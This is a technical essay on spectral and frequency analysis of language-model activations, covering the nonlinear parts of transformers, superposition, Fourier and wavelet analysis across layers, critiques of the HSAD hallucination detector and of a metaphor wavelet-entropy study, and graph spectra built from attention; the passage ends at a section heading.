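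On the token axis, harmonics can also appear at low frequencies. A wave with a period of 2.1 tokens has a harmonic with a period of 1.05, which is too short to capture with one sample per token, so aliasing makes it look like a wave with a period of 21 tokens. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) describes the same effect in images, where ReLU makes high frequencies interfere with lower ones.

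Two waves together create still more frequencies. Squaring their sum gives

(cos at + cos bt)² = 1 + (1/2)cos(2at) + (1/2)cos(2bt) + cos((a + b)t) + cos((a − b)t)

If the waves have periods of 10 and 12 tokens, the last two terms have periods of about 5.5 and 60 tokens. Both original waves are in BERT's MID-HIGH band, but the 60-token wave is in MID and the 5.5-token wave is in HIGH. Llama 3's feed-forward blocks multiply pairs of numbers computed from the same vector, so they produce these sum and difference frequencies directly. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Synthesizing InSAR Patches* (2020) reports harmonics and mixed frequencies of this kind inside a network that generates radar images.

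The same frequency band can therefore have different content at successive layers. If a probe finds topic information in the slow band at both layers, the residual stream may have carried it forward, or the block may have produced new slow variation from fast variation. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could give the block only the fast part of its input and measure how much slow variation comes out.

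### Attention and normalisation

An attention head is linear in its input vectors when its attention weights are held fixed. If each weight also depended only on the distance between the two token positions it connects, the head would be a linear time-invariant filter. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token delays the signal by one token.

In general, though, a head's weights depend on the tokens, so the head is a filter that changes with position and text. A filter that changes with position can create new frequencies even when its weights are fixed in advance. Suppose a head gives the current token the weight 1/2 + (1/2)cos(2πn/12) at position n, and the remaining weight to a first token that adds nothing to the output. A wave with a period of 10 tokens then comes out at half its original amplitude, along with two waves at a quarter of the original amplitude, with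 periods of about 5.5 and 60 tokens.

Removing the softmax from attention does not make a transformer linear. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that in one such design, each layer's output is a linear function of the input, but with coefficients that depend nonlinearly on the input.

Normalisation is also nonlinear. Before each block, most current models divide the token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, so doubling the vector has no effect on the block. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) lists this loss of scale as a limitation of linear approximations.

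Normalisation also makes features affect one another. Suppose a vector consists of one feature with strength 3. Adding a perpendicular feature with strength 4 increases the vector's length from 3 to 5, so after normalisation the first feature is 60 per cent as strong as before. Removing a frequency band has the opposite effect and strengthens whatever remains in the next block's normalised input. A control that removes another band of equal energy only partly corrects for this, because the two bands may have their energy at different tokens.

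### Nearly linear steps between layers

Despite all these nonlinear parts, the residual stream changes almost linearly from one layer to the next. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, collected token vectors before and after each layer, subtracted the means and scaled both sets to a total energy of 1. They then found the matrix A that best turns the earlier vectors X into the later ones Y:

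linearity score = 1 − minimum over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

A score of 1 means a single matrix reproduces the layer exactly. Scores were close to 1 in every left-to-right model tested, including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models, with a reported value of 0.99.

Much of this comes from the residual stream, which copies each layer's input forward. Suppose a layer adds a vector that is a tenth as long as its input and unrelated to it. Predicting that the output equals the input would then score 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each block adds relatively little, and that the score drops significantly when they subtract the layer's input from its output. For BERT, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) reports that a linear map leaves 30 to 60 per cent of the variance in the feed-forward contribution unexplained.

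The high score still matters for frequency analysis, because multiplying every token's vector by the same matrix mixes the coordinates but creates no new frequencies along the text. A score of 0.99 therefore means at most 1 per cent of the energy after a layer comes from frequencies the layer created. Most of a strong band carries over from one layer to the next, but a weak band could be mostly new, and small changes can add up over dozens of layers.

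The average can also hide large errors on a few tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the linear map fitted most tokens well but had much larger errors on a few. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that these few tokens strongly influence the model's behaviour. They also found that removing some of the most linear layers, or replacing them with fitted matrices, hardly affected performance. This doesn't prove that those layers are linear, because removing or replacing an unimportant nonlinear layer could also have little effect.

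### Exact linear maps for a single text

One can also find matrices that reproduce a model's output exactly, but only for one text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, runs a model on a text and then treats three kinds of number as constants:

- the attention weights;
- the number by which each normalisation step divides;
- the nonlinear factor in each feed-forward block. The Swish function, for example, is x · sigmoid(x), and Golden freezes the sigmoid part in models that use it alone.

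The remaining operations are linear, so the final vector y is a sum of one matrix per input token, each multiplied by that token's starting vector:

y = Σ Jᵢ xᵢ

In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the error was about a millionth of the output's size at 32-bit precision. Like filter weights, the matrices show how each earlier token contributes to the prediction, but they must be recomputed for every text.

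A linear map can match a nonlinear function exactly at one input and still be wrong nearby, so the small error is not evidence that language models are nearly linear. For example, x² is x times x, and freezing one factor at 3 gives the linear map 3x. This map is exact at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16. Even at x = 3, its slope is 3, while the slope of x² is 6. Golden likewise notes that the matrices are not accurate for nearby inputs. An ordinary derivative, by contrast, predicts the effect of a small change but doesn't reproduce the output.

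The matrices also depend on which factors are frozen. Llama's feed-forward blocks compute Swish(Wx) times Zx, where W and Z are matrices. Golden freezes Swish(Wx) and keeps Zx. Freezing sigmoid(Wx) and Zx instead, and keeping Wx, would give a different matrix that reproduces the output just as exactly. Golden finds that a few directions account for most of each matrix, and that many of them correspond to words related to the prediction, such as "bridge" for a sentence about a bridge. A useful check would be whether the same words appear when other factors are frozen.

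### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis concerns how a network stores information and leaves open how it computes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalises it as an exact version of the sum that an SAE fits: every activation equals z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where the a's are directions and only a few of the strengths z are nonzero. If this holds at every token, filtering the activations along the text is the same as filtering each feature's strength:

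Filter(Σ zᵢaᵢ) = Σ Filter(zᵢ)aᵢ

A researcher can interpret a filtered vector as slow or fast changes in concepts when those concepts are stored as directions. If a concept is stored some other way, its filtered vector can mean something else.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says a demanding version of the strong form is almost certainly false for transformer language models. The weak form has many supporting examples, such as directions for sentiment and truthfulness. But Lee and colleagues object that it is nearly impossible to refute, because any nonlinear feature can be counted as one of the exceptions it allows.

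The result can also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes identified black and white stones with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my stones" from "your stones" with 99 per cent accuracy. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't in general compute the colour from those two facts.

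Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, layer, feature, data and acceptable error for each claim about linearity, and whether the feature is merely readable or the model uses it. They also point out that the main theoretical results apply to the last layer, while experiments usually show the clearest linear features in the middle layers.

### Circular features

Days of the week are the best-known exception to the idea that each concept is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar SAE directions and found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Real data rarely meet this definition exactly, so they scored how close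 each of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 came to meeting it. The weekday circle ranked 9th, the year circle 15th and the month circle 28th.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

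Engels and colleagues still consider a circle linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane that can be added to other features. But averaging points on a circle can give misleading results. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle and a text alternates between Monday and Wednesday. A low-pass filter would average the two days to a point in the direction of Tuesday, at 62 per cent of the circle's radius. In Mistral, the angle seems to determine the day, so putting the filtered activation back into the model could make it behave as if the text had mentioned Tuesday.

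The model doesn't seem to average days like this. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences with varying degrees of uncertainty about which of two days was meant. As the uncertainty grew, most activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke rather than around the circle towards the other day.

Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues also tested this idea. Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside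 the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Weekdays are discrete, so these results may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour.

The same study provides some of the clearest evidence that features add. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and made six more versions of each by substituting the other days. The activations for a given day varied widely between excerpts, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced this to 0.23. About seven eighths of the squared scatter was therefore a shift that all seven days shared, as expected if the context adds its own vector.

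### How many directions fit in one vector

A layer can store more features than it has coordinates if few features are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can store three features in two coordinates. If one feature is active with strength 1, its vector has a dot product of 1 with the activation and the other two have −0.5, so a threshold can identify the active feature. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same activation as when none is active.

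Compressed sensing recovers sparse signals from too few measurements. Here the measurements are the d coordinates of the activation, and the signal is sparse because at most k of the m features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares the classical results with what a linear read-out can do. The classical method picks, from all lists of feature strengths that reproduce the activation, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A linear read-out computes only one weighted sum of the coordinates for each feature.

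| Read-out | Must work for | Coordinates needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest strengths | Every set of k features | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Weighted sums | Every set of k features | k² log m is enough, and nearly that many are necessary |
| Weighted sums | A typical set of k features | k log m is enough |

The number of dimensions needed, d, depends on how errors add up. When a probe measures one feature, every other active feature adds an error equal to its strength times its overlap with the probe. In the worst case all k errors have the same sign, so each has to be smaller than about 1/k of the tolerance. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow in proportion to k². In a typical case the errors partly cancel and their total grows only with √k, so d only has to grow in proportion to k.

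Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a formula for the typical case. With random directions, strengths of at most 1 and no noise, every error is smaller than ε with probability at least 1 − p if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/p)

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates. With 16,384 features, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula allows 19 active features. We can guarantee success for every possible set of active features by using the largest overlap between any two directions, which would be about 0.12, but this allows only four active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU read-out can also identify random sets of active features when the expected number of active features is up to the order of d/log m, the same scaling as Vompa's.

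Real networks meet these conditions only roughly. Their directions are not random, and weak features are easily lost in the errors from stronger ones. The classical theory also assumes the directions are known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. An SAE has to learn them from the activations, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a model can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Vompa adds that standard SAE encoders are essentially linear read-outs with a threshold, so they may miss features that a transformer could recover over several layers.

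Low-pass filtering makes this recovery harder for rare features. If a feature is active with strength 1 on 10 of 512 tokens, averaging over the text reduces its strength to about 0.02. Ten features that are active on every token keep their full strength, and in 2,304 dimensions they typically add an error of about 0.07 to the output of a probe that points along the rare feature's direction. The probe then can't detect the rare feature unless it has been trained to ignore the other ten.

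## Treating the layers as time: Fourier and wavelet analysis across depth

Language models have between a dozen and about a hundred layers, so a signal along the layer axis is much shorter than most texts. A more basic difficulty is that every layer has its own weights. The frequency of a pendulum's swing is a property of the law it follows at every moment. A transformer has no such fixed law across its layers, so a wave across depth doesn't imply that anything in the network oscillates.

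*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) traces the idea of depth as time to the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, which resembles how Euler's method follows a smooth path in small steps. The paper also finds that the motion from layer to layer does not by itself determine what the network computes.

### What a few dozen samples can resolve

The frequencies in a Fourier transform of N samples are 1/N cycles per sample apart. With 32 layers, the longest periods are 32, 16, 10.7 and 8 layers. A wave with a period of 22 layers falls between the first two, so its energy spreads over both, which is called leakage, and it looks like a mixture of two waves. The samples are also far from independent. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) took two readings per layer of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, and neighbouring readings of a coordinate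 typically had correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers.

They also found that most coordinates start small, grow with depth and tend to keep their sign. This growth causes leakage too. A coordinate that grows in a straight line over 32 layers has no rhythm, but the Fourier transform puts 61 per cent of its variance across layers into the wave with a period of 32 layers and another 15 per cent into the wave with a period of 16. An analyst who looks for the strongest frequency will therefore find a false slow rhythm in every such coordinate.

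Subtracting a fitted line removes the growth, but it also removes most of any real slow pattern, because a line and a slow wave are hard to tell apart in such a short signal. A straight line accounts for about 99 per cent of the energy in the DCT's slowest wave and 61 per cent in a sine wave that completes one cycle.

The size of the steps also changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' contributions relative to the residual stream drop sharply near the middle and stay small until the last few layers. A single spectrum for the whole network averages over these two regimes.

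Edge effects are also worse across layers than across tokens. A window nine samples wide extends past the end of the signal when it is centred on any of the four positions nearest either end. This affects 8 of the 512 positions in a long BERT input, compared with 8 of the layers in a 24-layer model.

### HSAD, a hallucination detector

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, present a detector called HSAD (Hidden Signal Analysis-based Detection), inspired by the use of brain signals to detect human lies. It works in four steps:

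1. At the last token of the model's answer, HSAD records four vectors in every layer: the output of the attention block, the residual stream after that output is added, the output of the feed-forward block, and the residual stream at the end of the layer.
2. It strings these together from the first layer to the last. Each coordinate then has a signal of 128 samples in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and 112 in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28.
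3. It takes the Fourier transform of each signal and keeps only the largest amplitude, ignoring the constant term. This gives one number per coordinate.
4. A small neural network, trained on labelled answers, turns these numbers into a probability of hallucination.

The labels come from an automatic score of how similar the answer is to a reference answer, so a correct answer in unusual words can count as a hallucination.

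Li and colleagues compared HSAD with ten other detectors and claim a gain of over 10 points on several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table below gives AUROCs multiplied by 100. The last three columns come from *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) and show detectors that Li and colleagues left out. SAPLMA is an ordinary classifier trained on the model's activations. TSV adds a learned vector to a middle layer so that true and false answers separate better at the last layer.

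| Model and questions | HSAD | Best of the ten baselines | SAPLMA, all labels | TSV, 32 or 64 labels | TSV, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 82.5 | 81.3 (HaloScope) | 81.7 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 92.1 | 73.4 (HaloScope) | 82.0 | 79.8 | 84.2 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 94.7 | 76.6 (HaloScope) | 81.5 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Qwen, NQ Open | 88.3 | 65.7 (HaloScope) | 67.9 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
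| Llama, TruthfulQA | 81.5 | 71.4 (perplexity) | 78.2 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 86.7 | 80.2 (SelfCKGPT) | 83.7 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Llama, SciQ | 85.5 | 77.1 (CCS) | 77.3 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| Llama, NQ Open | 80.7 | 62.7 (HaloScope) | 62.8 | 76.1 | 78.0 |

HSAD beats the best of the ten baselines by more than 10 points in five of the eight comparisons. On TruthfulQA the gain is 10.1 points with Llama but only 1.2 with Qwen.

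The comparison also favours HSAD because none of the ten baselines trains on a fully labelled set. *HaloScope* (2024), for example, estimates which of a model's unlabelled answers are truthful and trains a classifier on those estimates. When TSV is trained with all labels, HSAD beats it in four comparisons and loses in four. But HSAD beats SAPLMA in every comparison, by 0.8 to 20.4 points, so it may well use information that a plain classifier misses.

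These differences are uncertain because the scores may not come from the same test answers. Of the 80 baseline scores that Li and colleagues print, 78 match those of Park and colleagues and the other two are swapped, which suggests that Li and colleagues reused published values.

### What HSAD's strongest frequency measures

Interleaving four kinds of vector can make the signal periodic whatever the network computes. If each kind has its own typical value, the signal repeats every four samples. Two of the kinds are readings of the residual stream and two are block outputs, which are usually smaller, so large and small values also alternate. For example, if a coordinate stays at 3 in the residual stream and the blocks add almost nothing, the signal is roughly 0, 3, 0, 3, and so on, and its only oscillation has a period of two samples.

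The coefficient of this fastest wave is the sum of the residual-stream readings minus the sum of the block outputs. The block outputs add up to the total change in the residual stream, so for L layers

coefficient = x₀ + r₁ + x₁ + r₂ + x₂ + … + r(L)

Here x₀ is the starting value, r is the value after each attention block, and x is the value at the end of each layer. The expression includes every residual-stream value except the last. Apart from a constant factor, it is the average of the coordinate over depth, and HSAD keeps the absolute value.

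If a coordinate keeps its sign and the block outputs are small, no other wave can be much stronger than the constant (zero-frequency) one, because every other wave multiplies the same values by factors no larger than 1. Fernando and Guitchounts's results suggest that many coordinates behave like this. For those coordinates, HSAD's "strongest frequency" is probably just the size of the average activation.

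HSAD also discards information needed to support a claim about dynamics. The classifier receives the largest amplitude without its frequency, so it can't distinguish a slow change over the whole network from a value that alternates from one sample to the next. It also can't distinguish growth from decline, because reversing the order of the samples leaves all the amplitudes the same.

To test whether the Fourier transform matters, Li and colleagues replaced it with the maximum value of each signal, and the detector became clearly worse. But the maximum loses most of the information in coordinates that stay negative. If a coordinate stays near −3 in the residual stream and the block outputs are near 0, the maximum is near 0, while the Fourier amplitude still reflects the 3. The mean of each signal, or its absolute value, would be a fairer replacement.

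In another test, Li and colleagues found that performance rose as they sampled more layers. They conclude that the process across depth should be treated as a whole, but averaging more noisy measurements would also improve performance. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that averaging the predictions of simple probes from several layers beats the best single layer in all nine conditions, by 0.0004 to 0.0086 in AUROC. Those probes use the raw activations and ignore the order of the layers.

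### Wavelets and conditional scale entropy

A wavelet transform shows where in the network a pattern occurs, which a Fourier transform over all layers does not. It replaces the Fourier transform's endless waves with a short one that fades out on both sides. The analyst slides this wavelet along the signal and stretches it to different lengths, called scales. Squaring the match between wavelet and signal gives an energy at each position and scale.

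Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (*Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, 2026) use wavelets to compare metaphorical and literal uses of a word, such as "crushed" in "The news crushed her hopes" and "The weight crushed the box". They record the residual stream at "crushed" after every layer and project each vector onto a direction v, which gives one number per layer. To find v, they subtract each layer's contribution in the literal sentence from its contribution in the metaphorical one, sum these differences over all layers and sentence pairs, and scale the result to length 1.

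They join the projected values with straight lines and extend the signal at both ends with constant values. They then apply the Morlet wavelet,

ψ(t) = exp(−t²/2) · cos(5t)

at scales of 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to the number of samples. At each layer position b, dividing each energy by the total gives shares p(a | b) for the scales a. The conditional scale entropy is the entropy of these shares:

H(b) = −Σ p(a | b) ln p(a | b)

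The entropy is zero if all the energy is at one scale and highest if every scale has an equal share. Chakrabarti and colleagues interpret high entropy as computation coordinated across many frequencies.

They wrote 25 pairs of sentences and tested five models, estimating a new direction for each model. In every model, the metaphorical word had higher entropy across a run of neighbouring positions.

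| Model | Layers | Positions with higher entropy | Relative depth | p for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 2–8 | 17–67% | < 0.001 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 5–13 | 21–54% | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0–12 | 0–33% | < 0.001 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 5–11 | 16–34% | < 0.001 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 24 | 0–13 | 0–54% | < 0.001 |

The p-values come from a cluster-based permutation test. If metaphor made no difference, swapping the labels within a pair would only reverse the sign of that pair's entropy difference. The researchers reversed signs at random 5,000 times and counted how often this produced a run at least as strong as the observed one. This corrects for testing many positions.

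The differences are small. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy ranges from 2.2 to 3.1 across positions, while the average difference between metaphorical and literal words at positions 5 to 13 is 0.017. At the strongest position, 18 of the 25 pairs had higher entropy for the metaphor, with p = 0.0008. Chakrabarti and colleagues put the effect size (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) at 0.34. With 25 pairs, an effect of that size would give a p-value of about 0.05, so the reported effect size and p-value are very unlikely to describe the same position.

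### Frequencies and edges in the wavelet analysis

The smallest Morlet wavelet, at scale 1, is centred on 5/(2π), or about 0.8 cycles per layer, which is above the limit of 0.5 that one sample per layer can represent. The energy at this scale comes from the corners where the straight lines between samples meet. For example, joining the samples of a wave with a period of five layers by straight lines creates a false copy at 0.8 cycles per layer, with one sixteenth of the wave's amplitude.

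Most of the larger wavelets extend beyond the data. The Morlet wavelet's bell-shaped envelope falls to about 37 per cent of its height at a distance of 1.4 times the scale. If the wavelet must fit within the data out to that distance, only scales 1 to 6 fit between the start of GPT-2 Medium and position 9, where the difference was strongest. Excluding scale 1 leaves 5 of the 25 scales. In GPT-2 Small, which has 13 samples, the same criteria leave only scales 2, 3 and 4 at the middle position. Chakrabarti and colleagues treat every scale up to the full length of the signal as trustworthy, but at many of these scales the energy depends heavily on the constant values they added at the ends.

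The entropy also doesn't measure breadth of frequency as its name suggests. The scales are evenly spaced, and wavelets at neighbouring large scales are almost identical: those at scales 20 and 21 have a correlation of about 0.98. A slow wave therefore matches many scales and a fast one only a few. Away from the edges, the energy of a single pure wave with period P at scale a is proportional to

a · exp(−(2πa/P − 5)²)

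The range of scales a wave covers grows in proportion to its period P, so doubling the period adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the entropy, even though the signal is still a single wave. An entropy difference of 0.017 could come from a period that is 1.7 per cent longer.

Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that multiplying every layer's contribution by the same constant leaves the entropy unchanged. They conclude that an entropy difference can't come from the size of any one layer's contribution, but this doesn't follow. Doubling only layer 20's contribution makes it larger relative to the others, which can change each scale's share and therefore the entropy.

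### A direction chosen from the same pairs

The formula for v adds up contributions over all layers, so the middle layers cancel, leaving the last vector minus the first. The first vectors in a controlled pair are nearly identical because the word is the same, so v is essentially the average difference between metaphorical and literal words at the last layer. It need not have the same meaning at layer 5. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes this kind of drift in representations as a significant obstacle to comparing layers.

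The choice of v also makes the two groups differ, because the researchers defined it so that metaphorical words move further along it than literal ones, on average over the pairs. The groups therefore have different trends across depth, which affect the energy at slow scales. The permutation test doesn't account for this, because it reverses the signs of the entropy differences while keeping v fixed. A stricter test would randomly swap the labels, then re-estimate v and recompute the entropies. Random labels would also produce a direction and two different trends, so this test would show how much entropy difference the procedure creates by itself.

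Chakrabarti and colleagues checked v by leaving out one pair at a time. In GPT-2 Medium, a direction estimated from the other 24 pairs separated the omitted pair correctly in all 25 cases. This is good evidence that v generalises to new sentences of the same kind, but they tested only the projection, not the entropy. They could have addressed the problem directly by computing the entropy of each omitted pair with the direction from the other 24.

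Their replication used 200 pairs of sentences from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation, taken from a corpus with labelled metaphors. When they estimated v from the controlled pairs, which avoids the circularity, only 107 of the 200 pairs had the expected difference in projection. GPT-2 Medium still had significantly higher entropy for metaphors, but at positions 0 to 4 (p = 0.013) instead of 5 to 13. When they estimated v from the 200 pairs themselves, the significant difference was at positions 5 to 10 (p = 0.003).

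They describe this as two independent datasets converging on the same depth. But the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.964, which puts them about 15 degrees apart, and this small rotation moved the effect to a range that doesn't overlap the first. The location is therefore sensitive to the direction used, though some difference appeared both times. The effect size was about 0.17. If the differences are normally distributed, the metaphor would have higher entropy in roughly 57 per cent of pairs.

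The results from the other four models are weaker replications than they seem because all five models processed the same 25 pairs. If the metaphorical sentences happen to have more abstract subjects, such as "news" instead of "weight", that difference could affect the results for all five.

The choice of measure raises another doubt. Chakrabarti and colleagues also tested the entropy of the energy in the layers' updates. With 10 pairs it was lower for metaphors (p = 0.003), but with 25 pairs it was higher (p = 0.002). They therefore prefer conditional scale entropy, for which the difference kept the same direction. The reversal also shows that p-values this small can be misleading in this setting. The cluster test corrects for the number of positions but not for the number of measures they tried.

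### Is the effect specific to metaphor?

Chakrabarti and colleagues used ten pairs of literal sentences to check whether complexity alone raises the entropy. One pair was "The knife cut the bread" and "The surgeon cut through the multiple layers of tissue". No position showed a significant difference, and the average difference over positions 5 to 13 was −0.0005. However, the complicated part comes after "cut", so it can't affect the activation at "cut" in these left-to-right models. The direction was also fitted only to the metaphor pairs.

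A second control used ten groups of three sentences with the same meaning, such as "She is a lightning bolt", "She is a speeding bullet" and "She is very fast". Both metaphors had higher entropy than the literal sentence, and they hardly differed from each other, so meaning is unlikely to explain the difference. But in this example both metaphors end in a noun and the literal sentence ends in an adjective, so the part of speech could explain the result. A literal sentence ending in a noun, such as "She is a fast runner", would help to separate the effect of metaphor from that of part of speech.

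### Controls for spectra across depth

Shuffling the layers tests whether their order matters, but the result depends on how the shuffle is done. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate of Llama's residual stream against its rate of change over 64 readings. The paths made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero after shuffling, and they interpret this difference as a sign of unstable periodic orbits. But almost any fluctuating sequence makes turns in such a plot, because the value rises while the rate is positive and falls while it is negative. Independent random numbers would make roughly a quarter of a turn per step, or about 15 turns in 64 readings. The near-zero result after shuffling suggests that the shuffle kept each value paired with its original rate of change. Recomputing the rates after shuffling would give a fairer comparison.

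For conditional scale entropy, a researcher could shuffle the layers' contributions, using the same order for both sentences in a pair, and add them up again. The signal would keep its start, its end and the sizes of its steps. If metaphors still had higher entropy, the effect would not depend on the order of the layers. For HSAD, the researcher could shuffle whole layers, keeping each layer's four samples together. This would leave the coefficient of the fastest wave unchanged. If the detector performed just as well, its performance would not depend on the order of the layers.

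Subtracting each layer's mean and dividing by its spread, both computed over many other texts, is a better way to detrend than fitting a line. It removes the growth that all texts share but keeps slow variation specific to one text. The same correction can be applied to positions in a text.

A detector based on spectra also needs a comparison with raw activations from the same layers, using the same labels and kind of classifier. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes such a control for a hallucination detector that uses differences between layers. The control averages the activations over the answer's tokens at each of the same layers and concatenates the averages, without taking differences. Any advantage of the original detector over this control must come from the differences.

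Finally, a researcher can run the same analysis on an untrained model with random weights. If each block adds an unrelated random vector, every coordinate follows a random walk across depth. On average, about 61 per cent of a random walk's variation around its mean is in the DCT's slowest wave, so even an untrained network should appear to have a slow rhythm. The words before "crushed" still differ between the two sentences, so one could estimate a direction v for the untrained model and compute the entropies in the same way. If metaphors still had higher entropy, the difference would have to come from the sentences, the architecture or the method, because an untrained model has learned nothing.

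## Spectra over the graph of attention between tokens

Graph signal processing measures frequency over any set of links between tokens, not just those between adjacent positions. Several researchers use the network's attention weights as the links. A pronoun and a noun 30 tokens apart are then close neighbours if the model attends strongly from one to the other.

### From attention weights to waves

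The usual construction makes one graph per layer, with the tokens as nodes. Each attention head has a table A in which A(i, j) is the weight that token i gives to token j. The analyst averages A with its transpose, which makes every link work in both directions, and then averages over the heads:

W = average over heads of (A + Aᵀ)/2

The matrix D has each token's total weight on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W, and its eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, serve as waves. The larger a wave's eigenvalue, the more the wave changes between strongly linked tokens.

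Suppose the first of three tokens is linked to the second, and the second to the third, each with weight 1. The rows of L are then (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). If an activation has the values 2, 2 and 5 at the three tokens, its energy divides as follows.

| Wave (before scaling) | Eigenvalue | Energy of (2, 2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 27 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 4.5 |
| (1, −2, 1) | 3 | 1.5 |

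The energies add up to 33, the signal's total energy. On a chain of any length, the waves are the same as those of the DCT. Filtering by position is therefore a special case of this method in which each token is linked equally, and only, to its immediate neighbours.

Researchers summarise such a spectrum with four measures.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
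| Dirichlet energy | Sum over all links of weight × (difference)² | 9 | How much linked tokens differ |
| High-frequency energy ratio | Share of the energy in the rougher half of the waves | 18% (the upper two waves) | How much of the signal is rough |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ p ln p, where p is each wave's share of the energy | 0.58 | How widely the energy is spread |
| Fiedler value | Second-smallest eigenvalue | 1 | How well the graph holds together |

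*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), which applies the method to AI agents' faulty use of tools, notes that the Dirichlet energy also equals the sum of each wave's eigenvalue times its energy. Here the sum is 0 × 27 + 1 × 4.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 9. The Fiedler value is zero if the graph has unconnected parts. It depends only on the attention weights, while the other three measures also depend on the activations.

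The term "spectral entropy" can refer to different quantities. In *Spectral Archaeology* (2026), it is the entropy of the eigenvalues, so it doesn't measure the activations.

The ratio and the entropy also depend on the signal's mean. Adding 10 to every value in the example gives (12, 12, 15). The Dirichlet energy is still 9, but the high-frequency ratio falls from 18 to 1.2 per cent. Activation vectors often share a large component across tokens, and the usual formulas do not remove it. A change in either measure may therefore only mean that this component has grown or shrunk.

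### True and false statements

Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compared true statements with false ones such as "Two plus two equals seven". In GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, the final layer's high-frequency ratio was 0.12 to 0.14 for true statements and 0.20 to 0.22 for logical contradictions. The effect sizes, corrected for small samples, were 1.05 to 1.20. Each group had only three runs per model, so even the largest effect gives a p-value of about 0.14.

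Other factual errors hardly changed the ratio. They raised the Fiedler value in the GPT-2 models, for example from 0.77 to 0.81, but lowered it in Phi-3-mini, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Qwen it fell from 0.80 to 0.20.

Noël built a detector that flags a hallucination when the final layer's Fiedler value is unusually high. It classified 71 of 80 statements correctly (88.75 per cent), compared with 75 per cent for a detector based on how improbable the text is under the model. Always answering "true" would score 62.5 per cent. Noël optimised the threshold for each subject area and describes no separate data for doing so, so the detector's score is probably too high. The detector would also miss the errors in Qwen, where the Fiedler value fell sharply.

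### Valid and invalid proofs

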